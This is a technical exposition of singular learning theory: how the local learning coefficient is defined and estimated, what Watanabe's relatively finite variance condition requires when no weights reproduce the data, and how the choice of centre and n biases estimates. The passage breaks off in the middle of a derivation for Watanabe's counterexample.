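# Realizability, the true distribution and the choice of n in estimates of the local learning coefficient

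## What is the local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss is around one particular setting of a neural network's weights, meaning roughly how many nearby settings do almost as well. A low value means that a great many do. Researchers use the coefficient instead of a parameter count to measure how complex a trained network is. They also track it through training, because sudden changes in it can mark when a network's internal structure changes.

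The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a part of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which different weights can produce the same predictions. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) defined the local version and proposed an estimator that runs on large networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller treatment. The theory is exact for Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. It does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which ends at a single setting (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

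### The true distribution and the two losses

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, assumes that the data points x₁, …, x_n are drawn independently from a probability distribution q, called the true distribution. The model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of its d weights. A prior φ(w) represents how plausible each setting is before any data arrive.

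The empirical loss at w is the average negative log-likelihood over the n data points in hand:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i|w).

For a network trained with the cross-entropy loss, this is the ordinary training loss. The population loss L(w) is the same average taken over q itself, so computing it requires knowing q. It equals the entropy of q, which doesn't depend on the weights, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

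Let w₀ be a setting with the lowest population loss in the region under consideration. The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), so that L(w) = K(w) + constant. K is zero at the optimum whether or not the model is any good. A poor model shows up in the constant, which then exceeds the entropy of q. (Lau and colleagues use the letter K for the whole divergence and subtract its minimum where they need to.)

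q is realizable if some setting of the weights makes the model equal to it, and unrealizable otherwise. Separately, the case is regular if the loss has a single optimum and curves upward from it in every direction, and singular otherwise, for instance when there are flat directions or many optima.

Two toy cases show that realizability and regularity are independent. In the first, the model consists of all normal distributions with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, and q is a skewed distribution with finite variance. No mean reproduces q, so q is unrealizable. The population loss is still a parabola in the mean, with its lowest point at the mean of q, so the case is regular. In the second, the model's mean is the product ab of two weights, and q is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model can match q exactly, so q is realizable, but every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is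 optimal, so the case is singular.

### Defining the coefficient by volume

Choose a small tolerance ε and ask what volume of weights has excess loss below it. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and the learning coefficient λ is the exponent that governs how fast:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The whole number m, called the multiplicity, is often 1, in which case the logarithmic factor disappears. To get the local coefficient λ(w*), one counts only the weights in a small ball around w* in which w* has the lowest population loss.

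Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, illustrate the definition with two losses in two weights:

- For w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.
- For w₁²w₂⁴, they fill a cross-shaped region whose area shrinks as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the disc keeps only a ten-thousandth of its area, while the cross keeps about a tenth. Furman and Lau also interpret the exponent λ as an amount of information. When ε is small, it takes about λ more bits to specify where the acceptable weights lie each time ε is halved.

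In a regular case, the low-loss region is approximately an ellipsoid in d dimensions. Its volume scales as ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. This also holds when q is unrealizable, so the normal model with a skewed q has λ = 1/2. In singular cases, d/2 is only an upper bound. The product model above has two weights and an excess loss of a²b²/2. Its coefficient is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two weights would have 1. Its multiplicity is 2 because the two lines of optima cross at the origin.

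Neither the number of flat directions nor the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is enough to find λ. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're measuring model complexity wrong*, compare w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ with w₁²w₂⁴. Both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. Lau and colleagues construct a loss, (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, that is zero along a whole line and also at one isolated point. The coefficient is 1/2 around the line and 1/4 around the point, so the point is more degenerate, although the loss doesn't stay exactly flat in any direction from it.

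Exact values come from algebraic geometry. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates after which K is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element is multiplied by u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d). The coefficient is then the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all patches of the new space. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ already has this form, with every h_j equal to zero, so its coefficient is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, which is 1/4. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies the volume element by |u₁|, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

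Mathematicians have carried out this calculation for only a few families of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks among them. For most networks of practical interest, the value is unknown and has to be estimated.

### From the free energy to the estimator

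The estimator starts from a Bayesian quantity, the free energy. For a ball B around w*, it is

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The factor exp(−nL_n(w)) is the likelihood of the data at w. The free energy of a region is therefore low when its weights fit the data well, or when many of them fit tolerably. For large n, Lau and colleagues adapt Watanabe's result for the whole weight space to obtain

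F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

Here and below, log is the natural logarithm.

A rough argument shows where λ log n comes from. If we ignore the sampling noise, n times the loss is nL(w*) + nK(w). The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above, so the integral is about exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n). This volume shrinks as n^(−λ), so minus the logarithm of the integral is approximately nL(w*) + λ log n. To include the noise and make the argument rigorous, Watanabe needs a condition called relatively finite variance, which holds automatically when q is realizable. In the regular case, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty for parameters in the Bayesian information criterion.

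One could now solve for λ, if only one could compute F_n. Integrating over millions of weights is out of the question. Watanabe avoids the integral with a family of weakened posterior distributions,

p_β(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w),

where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at β = 0 it is the prior. The free energy equals the average of nL_n(w) under p_β, integrated over β from 0 to 1. That average falls steadily as β rises, so there is exactly one β at which it equals the free energy. Watanabe proves that this value approaches 1/log n as n grows. Sampling at a single temperature can therefore stand in for the integral.

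He also proves what the average looks like when β is proportional to 1/log n. With E_β for the average over weights sampled from p_β, and in the notation of the local problem,

E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w*) + λ/β + smaller terms.

The λ/β follows from the volume law. If V(ε) scales as ε^λ, then under the weighting exp(−nβK) the quantity nβK has, to leading order, a gamma distribution with shape λ, and the mean of that distribution is λ. Rearranged, the equation gives the estimator:

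λ̂(w*) = nβ [E_β L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

In practice, one samples weights around w*, measures how much their average loss exceeds the loss at w*, and multiplies the difference by nβ. With a million data points, log n is about 13.8, so nβ is about 72,400. An average rise in loss of 0.01 would give an estimate of about 724.

Convergence can be slow when λ is small. In the realizable case, the standard deviation of the leading random term, relative to λ, is at most about 1/√(2λ log n). At a million data points, that is about 2 percent for λ = 100 but 38 percent for λ = 1/4. Another discrepancy arises because the theory's w* minimizes the population loss, while users have only the weights that training reached. Watanabe notes that nL_n is higher at the population optimum than at the best fit to the sample, by an amount that stays bounded as n grows but is much larger than d/2 in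 singular cases. Using the best fit as w* raises the estimate by that amount divided by log n.

### Keeping the samples near w* and drawing them cheaply

Watanabe's average runs over the whole weight space. To make it local, Lau and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on w*, so that the samples come from

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The constant γ sets how strongly the Gaussian pulls samples back. If γ is too small, the sampler can drift into a region of lower loss, and the estimate can be negative, though the true coefficient cannot. If γ is too large, the pull outweighs the effect of the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the loss's shape. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions on γ, the Gaussian gives the same coefficient as restricting samples to a ball.

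To draw the samples they use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) [−nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where ε is now the step size and L_B is the loss on a random minibatch of the data. Minibatches make the method affordable on large data sets, at the price, as Furman and Lau acknowledge, of the formal guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution. The step size matters most in practice. Steps that are too small leave the sampler short of equilibrium and the estimate too low, and steps that are too large make it unstable.

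### Where n enters

In the procedure that Lau and colleagues set out, n appears in four places:

- It is the number of data points over which L_n is an average.
- It sets the inverse temperature, β = 1/log n.
- Through nβ, it multiplies the gradient in every SGLD step. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a larger nβ concentrates the samples more tightly around the minimum.
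- Through nβ again, it multiplies the difference in loss at the end.

The derivation uses one number for all four. In a program, the numbers can differ because the data set fixes the number of points used to compute L_n, while the user can set a different n in the rest of the formula. We write N for the number of points when it differs from n.

The derivation depends on two assumptions, and both are open to question for networks trained on real data. The first is that a true distribution q exists and that the model's best approximation to it is well behaved. When researchers generate the data from a network of the same form as the model, they know q and it is realizable, but nobody can write down the q behind a collection of web text. The second is that n is a known number of independent draws from q. In a language model's training data, each token depends on the tokens before it, and neighbouring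 passages often come from the same document, so it is unclear what counts as one draw.

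## What must hold when no setting of the model reproduces the data?

The theory behind the estimator does not require the true distribution to be realizable, though some papers can give the impression that it does. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) call realizability "critical to standard results in singular learning theory" before mentioning a condition for the non-realizable case. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) lists realizability among the theory's assumptions.

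Watanabe's first formula for the average free energy, from 2001, covered singular models with a realizable true distribution q. He extended the results to unrealizable q only in 2010. The extended theory requires a bound on how much the loss varies from one data point to another, which *Math for AI safety* describes as "a mild variance bound". This bound can fail when q is unrealizable and singular, but it holds automatically when q is realizable, so an exposition restricted to the realizable case can leave it out.

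### Relatively finite variance and essential uniqueness

Let p₀ be the model's distribution at an optimal setting w₀, so that p₀(x) = p(x|w₀). The log density ratio

f(x, w) = log [p₀(x) / p(x|w)]

is the extra loss that w incurs on the single data point x, compared with w₀. It is negative for points that w predicts better. Write E for the average over q. Then E[f(X, w)] is the excess loss K(w), and the average of f over the n data points is the empirical excess loss, K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀).

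Watanabe assumes that there are positive constants c and ε such that, for every w with K(w) ≤ ε,

E[f(X, w)] ≥ c E[f(X, w)²].

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls this property relatively finite variance. If a setting near the optimum w₀ has a small extra loss on average, its extra loss must also be small on typical individual points. This rules out settings that do much better than w₀ on some data and much worse on other data, so that the differences nearly cancel on average.

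The definition of f assumes that all optimal settings give the same probability distribution p₀, a condition called essential uniqueness. Watanabe states this as a separate assumption, while Lau and colleagues count it as part of relatively finite variance. The inequality implies essential uniqueness, because the excess loss is zero at any other optimum w₁, so the mean square of f must be zero there too. Then p(x|w₁) equals p₀(x) for essentially every x that q can produce.

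Essential uniqueness can fail, as in the following example. Let q be the standard normal distribution in the plane, and let the model be a normal distribution with the same covariance and mean (a, 1 − a²). The population loss increases with the distance from the model's mean to the origin, so it is smallest at the two nearest points of the parabola, a ≈ 0.71 and a ≈ −0.71, which give different distributions. Which of them fits better varies randomly from sample to sample, and their total losses differ by an amount of order √n. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) derives the resulting random term of order √n in the free energy. With a million data points, √n is 1,000 and log n is about 14, so this term can be much larger than λ log n.

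This failure doesn't affect the local coefficient, because a small ball around one of the two settings excludes the other. But if optima with different distributions lie arbitrarily close to w*, as they would if the mean moved along a circle around the origin, no ball around w* excludes them all.

### Why the noise must shrink with the loss

The posterior depends on K_n, but λ describes the shape of K. The proof therefore has to control the difference between the two. Watanabe's 2022 review separates them as follows:

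K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξ_n(w), where ξ_n(w) = (1/√n) Σ [K(w) − f(x_i, w)] / √K(w).

The noise term ξ_n has mean zero and variance (E[f²] − K²)/K. This variance stays bounded near the optimum exactly when the relatively finite variance condition holds.

The weights that determine the free energy are those with K of about 1/n, where nK is about 1. If ξ_n is of ordinary size there, the noise in nK_n, which is √(nK) ξ_n, is also about 1. It can then change the free energy by a bounded amount but cannot change the λ log n term. Far from the optimum, where K exceeds n^(−r) for some r below 1/2, the noise is harmless because it is at most of order √n, while nK is larger than n^(1−r), which grows faster than √n.

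A bounded variance is not quite enough, because ξ_n has the form 0/0 at the optimum. For a normal model with mean a and variance 1, and with q the standard normal distribution, f = a²/2 − ax and K = a²/2. Each term of the sum in ξ_n is then √2·x when a is positive and −√2·x when a is negative, so ξ_n jumps as a passes through zero. Dividing by a/√2 instead of √K = |a|/√2 removes the jump.

With many weights, and optima that cross at singular points, there is usually no such convenient square root. Resolution of singularities supplies one. In Hironaka's coordinates K is a product of even powers, written u^(2k) for short, and u^k is a smooth square root of it. Relatively finite variance now says that E[f²] ≤ u^(2k)/c. It follows that f vanishes at least as fast as u^k wherever u^k is zero. Since f is analytic in the weights, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point,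 u^k must divide it:

f(x, g(u)) = u^k a(x, u),

where g maps the new coordinates to the weights and a(x, u) is again analytic in u. Substituting this into the average gives

K_n(g(u)) = u^(2k) − (1/√n) u^k ξ_n(u), where ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ [u^k − a(x_i, u)].

The noise term now has a definite value at every optimum, singular or not. As n grows, it converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. The proof needs both resolution, which gives K a smooth square root, and relatively finite variance, which makes f divisible by that root.

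### The renormalizable condition

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, reached the inequality by comparing two measures of how far w is from the optimum. One is the excess loss K(w), which depends on q. The other is D(p₀‖p_w), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best model distribution to the one at w, which does not. He calls the pair of q and the model renormalizable if there is a constant A > 0 such that, whenever D(p₀‖p_w) is small enough,

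K(w) ≥ A·D(p₀‖p_w).

Moving the model's distribution away from p₀ must therefore increase the loss proportionately. Watanabe takes the name from physics, where it refers to systems that follow a universal law after a suitable rescaling.

To get from here to the inequality, note that p(x|w) = p₀(x)e^(−f) and that both densities integrate to 1. Hence

D(p₀‖p_w) = ∫ p₀(x) [f + e^(−f) − 1] dx.

For small t, the expression t + e^(−t) − 1 is close to t²/2, so it is at least Bt² for some constant B > 0. Combining the two bounds gives

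K(w) ≥ AB ∫ p₀(x) f(x, w)² dx.

This is nearly the condition of relatively finite variance, but the average on the right is over p₀, not q. If q(x) never exceeds a fixed multiple of p₀(x), the difference only changes the constant. The bound on t + e^(−t) − 1 also assumes that |f| is small, but f can be large at rare data points even when w is close to w₀. In the 2012 paper, Watanabe avoids both problems by assuming the inequality with the average over q.

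### The four cases

The condition can fail only when q is both unrealizable and singular. The examples in the table are normal models with variance 1 in each direction.

| True distribution | Does the condition hold? | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable, regular | Yes | Either of the next two reasons | Mean a; q is standard normal |
| Realizable, singular | Yes | K is itself the divergence from p₀ | Mean ab; q is standard normal |
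| Unrealizable, regular | Yes | K rises quadratically in every direction | Mean a; q is skewed |
| Unrealizable, singular | Not always | K can stay nearly flat while the model's distribution changes | Mean on a curve that hugs a circle around the mean of q |

In the realizable case, p₀ = q, so K(w) = D(p₀‖p_w) and the renormalizable condition holds with A = 1. Near the optimum, E[f²] is about 2K. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) checks Watanabe's assumptions for a realizable family of normal distributions whose mean is a polynomial in the weights. For this family, E[f²] = 2K + K², and K is bounded because the weights range over a closed and bounded set. None of this depends on the shape of the set of optima.

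In the regular case, the loss curves upward in every direction, so K(w) is at least a constant times ‖w − w₀‖². The log density ratio is zero at w₀ and changes smoothly, so E[f²] is at most a constant times ‖w − w₀‖². The ratio E[f²]/K(w) is therefore bounded, whatever q is. For example, if the model has mean a and variance 1, and q has mean 0 and variance s², then K = a²/2 and E[f²] = s²a² + a⁴/4. A poor fit changes the constant c but not the power of a. Essential uniqueness also holds because there is only one optimum.

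When q is unrealizable and the model is singular, neither argument applies. Let J be the Hessian of the population loss at w₀, and let I be the average over q of the outer product of the gradient of log p(x|w) with itself, also at w₀. The matrix I measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects the log-probabilities of individual data points. If q is realizable, the two matrices are equal, so the log-probabilities don't change to first order in any direction where J is zero. If q is unrealizable, J can be zero in a direction where I is positive. A step of length s in that direction gives f a mean square of order s², while K rises more slowly than s², so no constant c can satisfy the inequality.

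Watanabe's 2010 paper gives an example. Let q again be the standard normal distribution in the plane, and put the model's mean at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from this point to the origin is 1 + a⁴, so near a = 0 the curve almost coincides with the unit circle around the mean of q. The excess loss is a⁴/2, but the leading term of f is −ax, where x is the first coordinate of the data point, and this term has mean square a². D(p₀‖p_a) is about a²/2, so the pair isn't renormalizable.

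The proof fails at the step that divides f by u^k. Here u^k is a²/√2, and f/u^k is approximately −√2·x/a, which has no limit as a goes to zero. With a million data points, nK reaches 1 at a ≈ 0.038, where the typical noise in nK_n is about 38. The sample then determines where the posterior concentrates, rather than the shape of the population loss. Weakening the likelihood with β = 1/log n doesn't solve the problem, because the noise in nβK_n at the point where nβK = 1 still grows in proportion to n^(1/4)/(log n)^(3/4).

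Many unrealizable singular cases do satisfy the condition. Suppose the model has mean ab and variance 1, while q has mean 0 and variance 3. No weights reproduce q, and the optimal weights form two crossing lines. But f depends on the weights only through the product ab, and the problem is regular in terms of ab, so the inequality still holds. The same argument works whenever the weights redundantly parameterize a regular family and can produce its best member.

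Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, use "singular" only for models that are not regular but have relatively finite variance. Under that definition, a result for all singular models does not cover Watanabe's example, and a reader who doesn't know the definition could miss this exception.

### What Watanabe proves under the condition

Besides relatively finite variance, the 2012 paper assumes that the weights range over a closed and bounded set with an analytically defined boundary, that the prior is a positive smooth function times a non-negative analytic one, and that f is analytic in the weights. None of these assumptions requires q to be realizable. Under them, Theorem 2 gives the free energy expansion that the estimator is based on, but for the whole weight space and with w₀ in place of w*. The remainder converges in distribution as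 n grows. If the model is wrong, its misfit enters the expansion through nL_n(w₀) but drops out of the estimator, which uses only the difference between two losses.

Theorem 4 adds the leading random term to the earlier formula for the average loss. For β = β₀/log n, with β₀ any positive constant,

E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + a remainder bounded in probability.

The random variable U_n has mean zero and approaches a normal distribution. At β = 1/log n, its term adds an error of U_n √(λ/(2 log n)) to the estimate of λ. This error goes to zero as n grows, so with exact sampling and w* = w₀ the estimator converges to λ even for an unrealizable q, provided the condition holds. Watanabe also derives an estimator that doesn't need w₀. It divides the difference in average total loss between two temperatures by the difference in 1/β, and also converges to λ.

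The proof substitutes t = nβu^(2k) into the weakened posterior, which turns the exponent into −t + √(βt) ξ_n(u). As β goes to zero, the noise term √(βt) ξ_n(u) vanishes, leaving the gamma distribution that produces λ/β. The first correction, of relative size √β, produces U_n, a factor that depends only on λ times an average of ξ_n over the optimal weights.

Watanabe shows that E[U_n²] < 1, but only when q is realizable. In that case E[f²] is about 2K near the optimum, so E[a(X, u)²] equals 2 at every optimum, and the bound follows. For an unrealizable q, relatively finite variance guarantees only that E[a(X, u)²] is at most 1/c. The same steps then give E[U_n²] < 1/(2c), a bound that can be much larger than 1.

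The realizable bound can fail. Let the model be normal with mean a² and variance 1, and let q be normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The condition holds and λ = 1/4 for every σ. Watanabe's formula for U_n gives E[U_n²] ≈ 0.46σ², which exceeds 1 when σ² is above about 2.2. The estimator still converges to 1/4, but its noise can be above the realizable bound.

The random term vanishes if, in every patch of the resolved space that attains λ, at least one of the powers k_j that determine λ is odd. The noise then has opposite signs on the two sides of the optimum and cancels. Every regular case meets this condition. An example that does not is K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which Watanabe takes from a neural network with three weights a, b and c. There λ = 3/4, and the powers that determine it are even.

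### The condition around a single w*

Lau and colleagues define the local coefficient by treating a ball around w* as the entire weight space and assuming relatively finite variance for that smaller problem. For the free energy formula, they also assume that w* is at least as degenerate as any other optimum in the ball. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) obtains the same two leading terms of the free energy for reinforcement learning, with a policy's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of the loss.

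A distribution q that is realizable over the whole weight space may not be realizable in a ball around w*. Suppose that a network of the same form as the model generated the data, so that q is realizable over the whole space. If w* is a local minimum with a higher population loss than the generating weights, no setting in a small ball around w* reproduces q. The local problem is then unrealizable, and if it is also singular, relatively finite variance must be shown separately. Synthetic data therefore ensure local realizability only where the model at w* matches the generating network.

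Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data. They also point out that the theory's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for many of its results. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but that doesn't show that a particular estimate is wrong.

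## What does the estimator return when the model is wrong?

Under relatively finite variance, the estimator converges to λ even if no weights reproduce q. But this result holds in the limit of infinite data, with the rise in loss measured from the population optimum w₀. Users have a finite sample and measure from the weights that training reached. In models with one weight, we can calculate how both differences affect the estimate and what happens when relatively finite variance fails.

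The table covers four such models. Each is a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. We assume a flat prior, perfect sampling and no localization term. The fitted weight ŵ minimizes the empirical loss. The calculations in this section are ours unless we cite a source.

| Model | λ | Estimate from ŵ as n grows | Average estimate from w₀ at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide normal: mean w; q has mean 0 and variance 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.36 |
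| Squared mean: mean (a², 0); q is standard normal in the plane | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.24 |
| Near-circle: mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)); same q | 1/4 | 1/2 | about −3 |
| Circle: mean (cos θ, sin θ); same q | 0 | 1/2 | about −90 |

The wide normal satisfies the condition because it is regular, even though it is wrong. The squared mean is singular but satisfies the condition because it is realizable. The near-circle and the circle do not satisfy it.

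### A wrong model with a single optimum

Let q be normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and let the model be normal with mean w and variance 1. For any data set with sample mean x̄,

L_n(w) = L_n(x̄) + (w − x̄)²/2.

The fitted weight is x̄. The sampled weights are normally distributed around it with variance 1/(nβ), so their loss exceeds L_n(x̄) by 1/(2nβ) on average. Multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of exactly 1/2, whatever σ and n are. A larger σ raises the minimum loss and makes x̄ vary more between datasets, but it doesn't change the curvature of the loss.

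Now measure from w₀ = 0 instead. The sample mean is σξ/√n, where ξ is a standard normal draw, and L_n(0) is higher than L_n(x̄) by x̄²/2. Hence

λ̂(w₀) = 1/2 − σ²ξ²/(2 log n),

which averages 1/2 − σ²/(2 log n). For σ² = 4 and n = 10⁴ the average is 0.28. The standard deviation from one data set to another is 0.31, and about one data set in eight gives a negative estimate. The bias is also very slow to disappear. Bringing the average within 0.05 of the right answer would take log n = 40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ data points.

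Watanabe proves in Theorem 5 of the 2012 paper that the fitted weight works for regular cases in general. If q is regular, then at β = 1/log n

E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + a remainder that goes to zero in probability.

Dividing by log n shows that, for large enough n, the estimate from ŵ differs from d/2 by less than any given positive multiple of 1/log n. The theorem doesn't require q to be realizable. The proof expands the empirical loss to second order around ŵ, where the posterior at this temperature is approximately normal. In the example, it was exactly normal.

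In an experiment in the same paper, even a large misfit had little effect on the estimates. Watanabe generated 100 data sets of 500 points each from a linear map of rank 3 with six inputs and six outputs, plus noise, and fitted maps of rank 1 and rank 2. The loss exceeded the entropy of q by about 36 per data point for rank 1 and about 6 for rank 2. For rank 1, the estimates averaged 5.50, with a standard deviation of 0.19, against a theoretical λ of 5.5. For rank 2, they averaged 9.93, with a standard deviation of 0.32, against a theoretical λ of 10. Watanabe used the version of the estimator that compares two temperatures, which needs neither w₀ nor ŵ.

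The weights in these low-rank models are redundant, since doubling one factor of the map and halving the other leaves the map unchanged. But the maps themselves form a regular family near the best one, so λ is half the number of independent directions in which the map can change. The rank 1 model has 12 weights and 11 such directions.

### Singular fluctuation

In the wide normal, the misfit left λ alone but changed the bias of the estimate from w₀. Singular learning theory has a second coefficient for effects of this kind, the singular fluctuation ν. Its definition uses the functional variance

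V_n(β) = Σ Var_β[log p(x_i|w)],

where Var_β is the variance over weights sampled at inverse temperature β. For each data point, this measures how much its log-probability changes from one sampled weight to the next. ν(β) is the limit of (β/2)V_n(β), averaged over data sets.

In a regular case, as Watanabe reports in the 2010 paper on the renormalizable condition,

λ = d/2 and ν = tr(IJ⁻¹)/2,

where I and J are the gradient matrix and the Hessian from the previous section. If q is realizable, they are equal and ν is also d/2. For the wide normal, I = σ² and J = 1, so ν = σ²/2 while λ is still 1/2. Misfit can also make ν smaller, as it does here when σ² is below 1.

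The trace also appears in an older formula, Takeuchi's information criterion, which modifies Akaike's. Akaike's criterion predicts a model's loss on new data by penalizing the model for its d parameters. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) explains that if the model is wrong, tr(IJ⁻¹) should replace d, which gives Takeuchi's criterion. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) proves that the Bayesian formulas agree with Takeuchi's for large n when the model is wrong but regular. In a singular case J has no inverse, so Takeuchi's criterion is undefined, but ν still exists.

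At β = 1, averaging the model's distributions over the posterior gives a prediction whose expected loss is L(w₀) + λ/n on new data and L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n on the training data. So λ determines how far the expected loss on new data exceeds L(w₀), and ν determines the gap between the two losses, which is 2ν/n. For the wide normal with σ² = 4, the expected loss on new data exceeds L(w₀) by 1/(2n), the same as for σ² = 1, but the gap is four times as large.

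Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, give an expansion that determines the average estimate from w₀. They assume relatively finite variance but not realizability. Divided by log n, their result becomes

average of λ̂(w₀) ≈ λ − ν/log n,

where ν is taken at β = 1/log n. For the wide normal this is 1/2 − σ²/(2 log n), the same as the direct calculation. They obtain it by putting β = 1/log n into an expansion for fixed β. If the multiplicity m is greater than 1, the volume law contributes a further −(m − 1)/log n, which this step misses. Both models in the table that satisfy the condition have m = 1.

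Imai had already found this bias in E_β[nL_n(w)], which statisticians use to approximate the free energy. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) identifies the bias as the singular fluctuation at β = 1/log n and proposes correcting it with an estimate of ν.

For regular models, the relative bias does not depend on the number of weights. It equals tr(IJ⁻¹)/(d log n). At a million data points, an estimate from w₀ is on average about 7 percent too low if the model is right, and about 29 percent too low if tr(IJ⁻¹) is 4d.

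In the regular case, nL_n(w₀) exceeds nL_n(ŵ) by tr(IJ⁻¹)/2 on average, which is also the value of ν. Using ŵ instead of w₀ as the centre therefore adds ν/log n to the average estimate, which removes the bias. In singular cases, ν and the average difference between nL_n(w₀) and nL_n(ŵ) are generally not equal.

### The fitted weight in singular cases

In the squared-mean model, the optimum is a = 0 and the excess loss is K(a) = a⁴/2. The weights with excess loss below ε form an interval of length proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ξ for √n times the sample mean of the first coordinate, which is a standard normal draw,

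nK_n(a) = na⁴/2 − √n a²ξ.

At β = 1/log n the noise fades as n grows, and expanding in √β gives

λ̂(w₀) ≈ 1/4 − 0.24 ξ/√(log n) − 0.14 ξ²/log n.

With a million data points, the typical random error is about 0.06 and the average is 0.24. The coefficient 0.14 in the last term is ν at this temperature.

If ξ is positive, the fitted weight ŵ has a² = ξ/√n, and nL_n is lower there than at w₀ by ξ²/2. If ξ is negative, L_n is smallest at a = 0, so ŵ = w₀. The average drop is 1/4, more than the 0.14 that would cancel the bias. The average estimate from ŵ is 0.26, and the choice of centre hardly matters here.

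When there are many optima, the fitted weight can have a much lower total loss than an optimal weight. In Hironaka's coordinates, nK_n is nu^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u). If u^k can take either sign, completing the square shows that the fitted weight lowers the total loss by a quarter of the maximum of ξ_n(u)² over the optimal weights. This maximum can be large when the set of optima is large, because it is taken over more values of the noise. Watanabe's 2022 review gives a half instead of a quarter, but with the review's definitions, only a quarter agrees with the known average reduction of d/2 in a regular, realizable case.

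For example, suppose the data have k = 100 coordinates, q is standard normal, and the model's mean is a·v, where a is a number and v is a unit vector. The model's 100 adjustable weights are a and 99 that set the direction of v. The excess loss is a²/2, so every direction is optimal at a = 0 and λ is 1/2. The best fit points v along the sample mean and lowers the total loss by 50 on average. With a million data points and samples from all directions, the average estimate is about 0.46 from w₀ but about 4.1 from ŵ.

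This is why Watanabe remarked in 2012 that replacing nL_n(w₀) by nL_n(ŵ) is "not appropriate in singular model evaluation". The difference between the two isn't always much larger than d/2 in singular models, though. It averages 1/4 in the squared-mean model, where d/2 is 1/2. In the model with 100 coordinates it equals d/2 but is a hundred times λ.

A researcher who generates data from a known network can compute the estimate at the generating weights, w₀, so it has the bias that arises there. With real data, only trained weights are available, and these usually fit the sample better than w₀ does. A check at w₀ on generated data can therefore succeed without testing the error that arises at trained weights.

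### Watanabe's counterexample

The near-circle is the example that breaks the renormalizable condition. It has the same excess loss as the squared-mean model, and so the same λ of 1/4, but its noise shrinks only in proportion to a. With the same ξ as before, the leading terms are

nK_n(a) ≈ na⁴/2 − √n aξ.

The noise from the second coordinate is of order √n a² and matters less near the optimum. Whichever sign ξ has, the linear term pushes the lowest point of the empirical loss away from zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

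a* ≈ (ξ/(2√n))^(1/3).

For ξ = 1 and a million data points, a* is about 0.079. The total empirical loss there is lower than at a = 0 by

(3/2) n a*⁴ ≈ 0.595 n^(1/3) |ξ|^(4/3),

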